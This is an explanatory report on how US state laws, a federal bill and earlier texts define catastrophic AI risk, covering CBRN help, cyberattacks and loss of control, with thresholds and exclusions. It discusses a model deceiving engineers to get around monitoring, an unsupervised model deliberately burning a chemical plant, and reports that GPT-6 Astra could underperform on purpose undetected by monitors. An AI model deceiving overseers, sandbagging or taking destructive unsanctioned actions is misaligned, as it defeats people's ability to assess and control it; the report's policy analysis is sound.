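# Catastrophic Risk as a Legal Trigger in AI Law: Cyberattacks, Weapons of Mass Harm and Loss of Control

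## What is a catastrophic-risk trigger, and where is it law?

In AI law, catastrophic risk is a defined term for the danger that a highly capable AI model will contribute to harm on a very large scale. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law based on the term. These laws set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act uses a related term, systemic risk, and a bill in Congress copies the states' definition with small changes. Each definition works as a trigger, so when the facts meet it, a duty, a reporting requirement or a government power takes effect.

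Under the state laws, the harm must result from one of three causes: the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, committed a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or most other common complaints about AI, and they apply to very few AI companies.

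### The parts of such a law

A coverage test determines which companies the law applies to, a risk definition specifies which risks they must watch for, and an incident definition specifies which events they must report.

California's statute, SB 53, determines whom it covers in two steps, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws. First, anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, is a frontier developer. Second, a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Most of the heavy duties fall on large frontier developers, but smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements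 about catastrophic risk.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The statute counts computing power that a developer "intends to use", so the company is a frontier developer from the start of the run. It must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must cover. The company has to look for ways its model might contribute to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss through one of the listed causes, but the framework need not cover the model's other faults, which are left to other laws.

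Now suppose the company loses control of the model after release and one person is hurt as a result. One injury is far below the 50-person line in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the company must still report the event. The statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The company has 15 days after discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

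New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. Older descriptions of the New York law can be misleading because the version the legislature passed in 2025 had no revenue test and instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). A law-firm briefing from July 2026 still gives the $100 million figure (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but the amended text no longer contains it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

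The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses different thresholds. It defines a large frontier developer as one that over the past 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier, with further duties, begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory funded mainly by investors, with $200 million in sales and $3 billion in spending, would fall outside the states' "large" category but inside the federal one.

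### Why the laws count computing operations

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a modern AI processor, would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take just under four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

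Legislators worry about capability: whether a model can, for example, guide someone through making a pathogen or break into a power company. Nobody can measure that before the model exists. Computing power is a usable stand-in because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because developers have to budget for it in advance. SB 53 makes this reasoning fairly explicit. It directs the state's Department of Technology to review the coverage definitions every year and to favor tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders would need to know how many chips ran and for how long, and developers often keep that private.

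A model trained with more than 10^26 operations may still be of no use to someone making a weapon, and the state laws do not treat crossing that threshold as proof of danger. They require a large frontier developer to set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and then to assess its models against them. The assessment would be pointless if the amount of computation alone showed that a model was dangerous.

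The test can also exclude dangerous models. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. A second gap, which the findings do not mention, is that a frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system trained only on genetic sequences would probably not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it, even if it were better at designing a virus than any chatbot.

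Legislators disagree, perhaps without realizing it, about how the computing threshold should change as technology advances. California wants its definition of a frontier model to stay at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This is a relative standard, so the threshold should rise as the leading developers advance. The FRONTIER Act uses an absolute standard, the level that best captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill requires the responsible Commerce Department official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise it. Lowering it would require a new act of Congress.

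The first recommendations from California's yearly review are due by January 1, 2027, and they concern who the law covers, not how it defines catastrophic risk. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general rewrite the coverage definitions by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from a policy research group, but under the final law the legislature must vote on any update.

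### What the trigger can switch on

How much the term "catastrophic risk" matters in a law depends on its legal consequences. Legislators have attached four different consequences to it or to closely related terms.

The mildest is a duty to assess and publish. Before releasing a new model, a large frontier developer in California might test whether it gives expert-level help with a nerve agent. The developer must then publish a summary of the assessment and its result, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no pass mark, and a bad result does not by itself stop the release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three state laws, defends this light approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can. But a large developer must also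 comply with its own framework, so if it has written that it will not release a model above a certain danger level, that promise is enforceable. In New York, breaking it can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

A duty to report applies after an incident has occurred. If engineers discover that a model has been deceiving them in ordinary use to get around their monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must notify the state even if nobody has been hurt. The developer would not have to report the same deception if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

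The definition matters much more when it can keep a model off the market. New York's original RAISE Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm is the older term for much the same danger as catastrophic risk. The amended act has no such ban. It does forbid large developers to operate in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an emergency order suspending a model's release, or even its use inside the company, if the Secretary of Commerce found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

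Liability, the last of the four, decides who pays for harm. The state laws largely avoid it. If a frontier model helped someone poison a city's water, the victims could not sue under the RAISE Act, which creates no private right of action. They might still sue under ordinary negligence law, which the act leaves untouched. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators' draft would go further and place a duty of care on AI firms. Under such a duty, a developer that skipped a test any careful competitor would have run could owe damages for the resulting harm, though much would depend on whom the final text allowed to sue.

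### Where it is law

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt and the most demanding. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, to hire outside auditors every year and to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties would have run to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 followed a year later without any of these provisions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the most pro-regulatory bills failing and modest ones that mirror industry practice becoming law. This is right about bans and shutdown switches but fits less well with reporting and audits, since New York and Illinois have brought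 back the 72-hour deadline and Illinois has also revived the annual audit.

As of early December 2026, the laws and bills stand as follows:

- EU AI Act: in force since August 1, 2024; its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025.
- California SB 1047: never law; the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it in September 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.
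- California SB 53: signed September 29, 2025, and in force since January 1, 2026.
- New York RAISE Act: signed December 19, 2025, and amended March 27, 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois SB 315: signed July 6, 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits due from January 1, 2028, as Levi and colleagues note.
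- Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): not law; introduced July 23, 2026, and sent to two House committees, the last action in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

California's SB 53 is therefore the only one of the three state laws that has been in operation during 2026. New York's act will add little for a company that already complies with SB 53, because the March amendments rewrote the act to follow the California law closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

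Federal law could still override all three statutes. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The House bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

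## How do California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk?

California wrote the definition, and New York and Illinois copied it. It is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, and in AGORA's copy of SB 53 it is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. A danger is a catastrophic risk only if it satisfies every part of the sentence and no exclusion applies. A developer can therefore check the parts one by one to see whether its frontier AI framework must cover a particular danger.

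### The parts of California's definition

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a model can pose a catastrophic risk without having hurt anyone. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that no competent developer could have anticipated, and "material" excludes remote ones. The statute gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, so a developer that puts the chance of a mass poisoning at one in ten thousand a year has to decide for itself whether that risk is material, at least until a court rules.

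The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Development, storage and use cover risks that arise before a release or without one. If a company keeps its model on a badly guarded server and thieves could copy it, the risk comes from storage. If the company lets an unreleased model write and run code on its own network, the risk comes from use. A company that only builds products on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. Harm from its mistakes counts under the definition only if the original developer's own conduct, such as supplying the model, materially contributed to that harm.

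The causal test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause or even the main one, so a poisoning carried out by a person can still meet the definition.

The harm must also include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property losses are not combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would not qualify. Property can be tangible or intangible, which includes stolen cryptocurrency and probably erased data. A separate section of the act excludes losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to an airline's computers and the airline's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count.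 Harms other than bodily injury or property loss, such as a rigged election, do not count at any scale.

All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", a term the statute leaves undefined. An explosion is clearly one incident, but if a model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, $1.2 billion in all, its developer could argue that these were 600 incidents, each far below the damage threshold. A July 2025 draft would have defeated that argument. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that month, the draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature dropped the last five words. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which favors treating the thefts as one incident, but the deletion helps the developer.

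Finally, the incident must have one of the three listed causes: help with weapons, unsupervised conduct or evasion of control. Under the statute, unsupervised conduct counts only if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would arise from one of the causes it lists. If a frontier model that manages drug dispensing for a chain of hospitals made an arithmetic error and gave 60 patients a fatal dose, the harm would exceed the law's threshold. But the model would not have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control, and a fatal mistake is not normally murder. Although the hospitals and the developer might face ruinous lawsuits, the danger of such an error would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

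### What the definition excludes

The first of the three exclusions covers risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It would apply to a chatbot that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, but a developer could not rely on it merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that destroyed $3 billion of foreign equipment, the developer would not have to treat that prospect as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of state or foreign governments.

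The third concerns harm that a model causes in combination with other software, where the model did not materially contribute. This seems to add little, because the main sentence already requires a material contribution. It may simply reassure developers whose models are part of larger products that a fault elsewhere in the product will not count against them.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The second definition, in the Labor Code, helps determine which employee warnings the law protects. It is nearly identical to the first but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The law can therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company's published framework need not cover that model. Late amendments narrowed the first definition to frontier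 models, and it is unclear whether the drafters left the Labor Code definition unchanged on purpose.

### Critical harm in SB 1047

Much of this wording descends from SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), to give the bill its full title, used the term critical harm and listed four kinds:

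- mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model either carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a human done it;
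- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The fourth item in SB 1047's definition is a catch-all, which SB 53 lacks. It would probably have covered the hospital error, as well as disasters that legislators had not foreseen. But it also made the definition uncertain, because a developer cannot design a test for every harm that a court might later find comparable, as it can for a model's ability to help with nerve agents. The bill also did not say how many casualties counted as "mass" casualties. This uncertainty mattered because SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

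SB 1047's cyberattack item was narrower than SB 53's in one respect and broader in two. It covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. SB 53 covers a cyberattack on anyone, so a large enough theft of data from a retailer could qualify. But SB 1047 also covered attacks by a human hacker using a model's precise instructions, while SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. SB 1047 also allowed the damage from a "series of cyberattacks" to be added together, which is doubtful under SB 53 because it requires a single incident.

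SB 1047 treated a model's escape from control as a safety incident that developers would have had to report, not as a critical harm. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the escape of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. SB 53 made evasion of control a separate cause of catastrophic risk, so a developer has to look for it in advance.

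SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures every year with California's consumer price index, while SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the property test will slowly become easier to meet unless the legislature changes it.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticized the test for which models the bill covered; these features of critical harm were not his reason for the veto. He wrote that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings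 or involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

In his veto letter, Newsom accepted that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that the state should not regulate risks to national security. After the veto, he convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations.

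SB 53 does little to address the governor's main objection to SB 1047. It still selects models by computing power, and its revenue test focuses it even more on big companies. The larger change is that SB 53 drops the ban on release, so the definition of catastrophic risk no longer determines whether a developer may release a model. The drafters also made the definition more precise by removing its vague catch-all.

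The list of causes was narrowed once more before the bill passed. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill separately defined "dangerous capability" as a model's ability to give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, evade control, or, with limited human intervention, commit extortion, theft or any "serious or violent felony".

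By September the drafters had folded this list into the definition of catastrophic risk and cut it back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the hearing on September 11, explains that the bill's narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Four of the changes matter most here:

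- Helping a human with a cyberattack came off the list, because the requirement that the model act unsupervised now applied to cyberattacks too.
- "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is harder to satisfy.
- Murder and assault replaced the broad category of serious or violent felonies.
- The drafters added exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost equity.

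The third of these leaves a gap. The July text would have covered arson, because it is a serious felony in California. Suppose an unsupervised model with authorized control of a chemical plant deliberately overheats a reactor and burns down $1.5 billion of equipment, without killing or injuring anyone. It has not broken into anything, and it has not threatened or robbed anyone. The plant's owner could argue, perhaps correctly, that the model evaded control. If that argument failed, the fire would fall outside the definition.

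The final text broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people in the July draft to more than 50. The committee's September summary gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which overstates it because serious injuries count equally.

### New York's two definitions

Like SB 1047, New York's original RAISE Act used the term critical harm, but it defined the term differently. It required the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and it covered only two causes of that harm, with no catch-all for others. One was a CBRN weapon. The other was a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it, as long as the crime involved intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

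In an older copy of the act's text in the legal database Counsel Stack, loss of control was something developers had to test for, rather than a route to critical harm. A developer's safety protocol had to describe how the company would check for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and whether the model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase that risk. The protocol also had to consider whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model.

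The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusions. The legislative findings also follow California's. Both legislatures declare a concern that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, but New York leaves out California's explanation, which names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

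The exchange strengthened New York's law in some ways and weakened it in others. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and evading control became a listed cause. But the broad reference to crimes in the penal law was narrowed to cyberattacks and four named crimes, and the ban on deploying a model at unreasonable risk was removed. Losing the ban mattered more, because a wider definition would have done little for safety if its only effect was a longer published report.

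### The three enacted texts compared

The table compares California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The first eight rows cover the definition itself, and the last three cover nearby provisions that affect its scope or how it might change.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
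|---|---|---|---|
| State of risk | Foreseeable and material | Same | Same |
| Causal link | Developer's activity will materially contribute to the harm | Same | Same |
| Level of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same | Same |
| Number of incidents | One | Same | Same |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Same | Same |
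| Unsupervised conduct | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including by false pretense | Same | Same; no mention of fraud |
| Evasion | Evading the control of developer or user | Same; no further condition | Same |
| Exclusions in the definition | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software, if the model did not materially contribute | Same | Same |
| When a company becomes a frontier developer | It starts training and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power | Same | It starts training with enough computing power; no mention of intended use |
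| Outside access that is not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Also for researching it |
| Official review | Yearly, first due January 1, 2027; coverage terms only | Yearly from January 1, 2028; any part of the act | Yearly, first due January 1, 2029; any part of the act |

Law-firm summaries disagree about two of these entries, but the text of the statutes resolves both disagreements. Some summaries add a condition to New York's evasion clause. In the New York State Senate's current text, dated April 3, 2026, the clause ends after "its frontier developer or user", as California's does. The confusion may come from a neighboring provision on critical safety incidents, which requires a developer to report a deceptive model only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That condition applies to the reporting duty, not to the definition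 of catastrophic risk.

The Illinois act, as passed by the General Assembly, lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". Some summaries add fraud, which the act does not list separately. The act still covers some fraud, because theft by false pretense means obtaining someone's property by lying to them. An unsupervised model that impersonated a supplier and persuaded a bank to wire it $1.2 billion would be covered. The list would not cover a model that published false rumors to drive down a rival's share price, because the model would not have stolen anything, though it might have been covered if the act had listed fraud.

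Illinois also differs from California and New York on when a company becomes a frontier developer. California and New York count computing power that the company intends to use. Illinois omits the reference to intended use, so a company a week into a six-month training run could argue that the act does not yet apply because it has not reached 10^26 operations. A developer could not make that argument in the other two states, and it is weak even in Illinois because the act also covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model.

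The same words can have different legal effects in each state because none of the three acts specifies whose criminal law determines what counts as assault or theft. SB 1047, by contrast, had referred to California's Penal Code. In New York, assault generally means injuring someone, but in Illinois it means making someone reasonably expect a blow. The blow itself is battery, which the Illinois act does not list. Read strictly, the act might therefore not cover an unsupervised model that physically injured 60 people. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the clause's obvious purpose, but the example shows the risk of copying a list of crimes from one state's law into another's.

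### Why the states copied one another

Illinois legislators copied much more from California than the definition. An earlier Illinois bill repeated California's legislative findings nearly word for word. Another, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), copied the title of California's statute and its plan for a public computing cluster, which it renamed from CalCompute to ILCompute. It went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, but SB 315 became law instead.

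Part of the explanation is that Congress had not acted. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling to. It described the signing as part of a state-led push for a national framework. States can build such a framework only if their laws agree, and California's text was available. That text had also survived industry opposition and been signed by a governor, which probably made it easier for other governors to accept. New York's original bill was more demanding. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also required outside audits, but the final law does not.

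The states may also have aligned their definitions to protect their laws from federal preemption. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned laws in two large states could better withstand preemption challenges. This is doubtful as a legal argument, because Congress can expressly override three identical statutes as easily as three different ones. Alignment helps more in the political argument. The usual case for preemption is that companies cannot be expected to follow a patchwork of conflicting rules, and these three states do not conflict on the meaning of catastrophic risk.

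The main benefit of the shared definition for developers is that they can reuse their work. A company that has tested whether its model helps with nerve agents can use the same test, internal threshold and largely the same published summary in all three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, finds that companies already set up for California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" to their frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting for Illinois. Illinois's annual audit is the large exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise treats the three laws as a common regulatory model with additions in Illinois. The shared definition saves developers much more effort in deciding which risks to look for than in meeting each state's deadlines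 and filing requirements.

The shared definition could also make it easier to connect the state laws to a future federal one. All three acts let officials designate a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents, which developers can then follow instead of the state's. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate "the catastrophic risk". Because the three states mean the same thing by that phrase, a single federal standard could meet the purpose requirement in all of them, though Illinois would also require equivalent independent audits.

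The disadvantage is that New York and Illinois also copied the gaps in California's definition, so the hospital error, the factory fire and the 600 separate thefts raise the same difficulties in all three states. A state that fixed any of these gaps on its own would end the uniformity that developers value. California has no official process for revisiting the definition, because its yearly review leaves it out. The first official recommendation to change the definition is therefore more likely to come from New York, whose yearly reports begin in 2028 and may propose amendments to any part of the act.

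## Why are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control listed together?

The three subjects on California's list of causes appeared together in a presidential order in 2023, and diplomats, AI companies and the governor's own experts had all used versions of the list before SB 53 passed. Some wording stayed almost the same from one text to the next, but the cyber item changed a good deal.

### From the 2023 executive order to SB 53

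Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The definition required broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such a risk: a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

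The order introduced these three items with "such as", so another serious danger could also qualify, whereas the state lists are closed. It set no number of deaths because it covered models based on what they could do, even if their developers had added safeguards. In an annotated copy of the order from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explains that the order mentions easy modification because companies often train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but other people can cheaply undo that training.

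Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the states later adopted. A much lower threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The states did not adopt this lower threshold, so their laws probably do not cover specialized virus-design models.

A few days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They distinguished deliberate misuse of the most capable models from unintended "issues of control". They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They said fairness, bias and privacy needed attention too, but put these in a separate paragraph from the dangers of frontier models,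 a division the state laws keep.

At the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they recognized two ways a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks": helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They did not name cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons, so the three-part list was not yet settled.

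AI companies were meanwhile writing their own lists. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger levels for its models, in December 2023. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then and found that they tend to concentrate on predefined categories such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and cyberoffense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior as the current area of consensus. Companies usually test for self-improvement or autonomy rather than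 for loss of control itself, because a model would need those abilities to escape control.

SB 53 borrows most clearly from the working group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks by the strength of the evidence, following an earlier international scientific report. It lists scams, bias and privacy violations as risks with established evidence of harm. It lists widespread labor market disruption, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" as risks with "unclear but growing evidence". SB 53's legislative findings name the last three in the same order and leave out the labor market. California therefore based its statute on risks for which its own experts considered the evidence incomplete. It must have acted because of how severe the harm could be, since the evidence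 was stronger for scams, bias and privacy violations, which it left out.

| | Weapons | Cyber | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons | Enabling powerful cyber operations | Evasion of human control or oversight |
| Bletchley (November 2023) | Biotechnology | Cybersecurity | Unintended issues of control |
| Seoul (May 2024) | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Not listed | Evading human oversight |
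| California Report (June 2025) | Biological attacks | AI-enabled hacking | Loss of control |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Evading the control of developer or user |

Much of SB 53's other wording came from SB 1047, but SB 53 is closer to Biden's order in treating evasion of control as a danger in its own right. President Donald Trump had already revoked that order, on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

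### The reasons for the grouping

People who defend the list usually start with scale, since each of the three could do enormous harm in one event. A released pathogen is the clearest case. Chin describes a direct route from a capable model to mass casualties, in which someone uses the model's help to make an agent, releases it, and many people die. A cyberattack can quite easily destroy a billion dollars of property, but killing 50 people with one would be harder. Estimates for loss of control vary the most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, some specialists think human extinction is plausible and others think such outcomes are implausible. Scale alone cannot explain the list, however, because the hospital model that gives 60 patients a fatal dose also does great harm in one event.

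A better explanation for leaving out the hospital error is that all three listed dangers grow as models become more capable. Chin distinguishes between a model succeeding at something people don't want and failing at something they do want. The hospital error is the second kind. A more capable model would probably make fewer dosing mistakes, but it would also give more accurate information about nerve agents and write better attack code. This fits a law that selects models by computing power, because a larger training run tends to make the listed dangers worse and ordinary errors rarer.

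The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two conditions for loss of control besides capability. The model must tend to use its abilities against human wishes, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Capability and this tendency need not increase together. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior.

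Developers can also test for these dangers before release, which makes a duty to assess them practical. This reasoning is partly circular, because a danger that companies have learned to measure is more likely to end up in a statute, whether or not it is the worst one. Chin studied six catastrophic risks and chose CBRN, cyber offense and sudden loss of control because the leading laboratories already test for them.

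The tests for the three risks also differ in reliability. For cyberattacks, an evaluator can give the model a copy of real software and see whether it finds a way in. Weapons are harder to test because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent. They often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons. Tests for loss of control are the least reliable, since models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. A model that hid its abilities this way could also look harmless in a weapons or cyberattack test, which is a good practical reason to assess the three risks together.

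Paying damages afterwards may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues warned of "potentially irreversible harms", and Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harm would remove the chance to learn from accidents, which is how older high-risk industries became safer. The damages could also exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. If a safeguard cost $20 million a year and removed the risk, the public would gain but the developer's owners would not, so the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade them to buy it.

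This argument is strong for a pandemic or a model that nobody can recover, but much weaker for harms that barely meet the statutory minimum. If an unsupervised model stole $1.1 billion from a bank, a large developer might be able to repay all of it, and repayment would fully remedy the financial loss. The state laws still put that theft in the same category of risk as an engineered plague.

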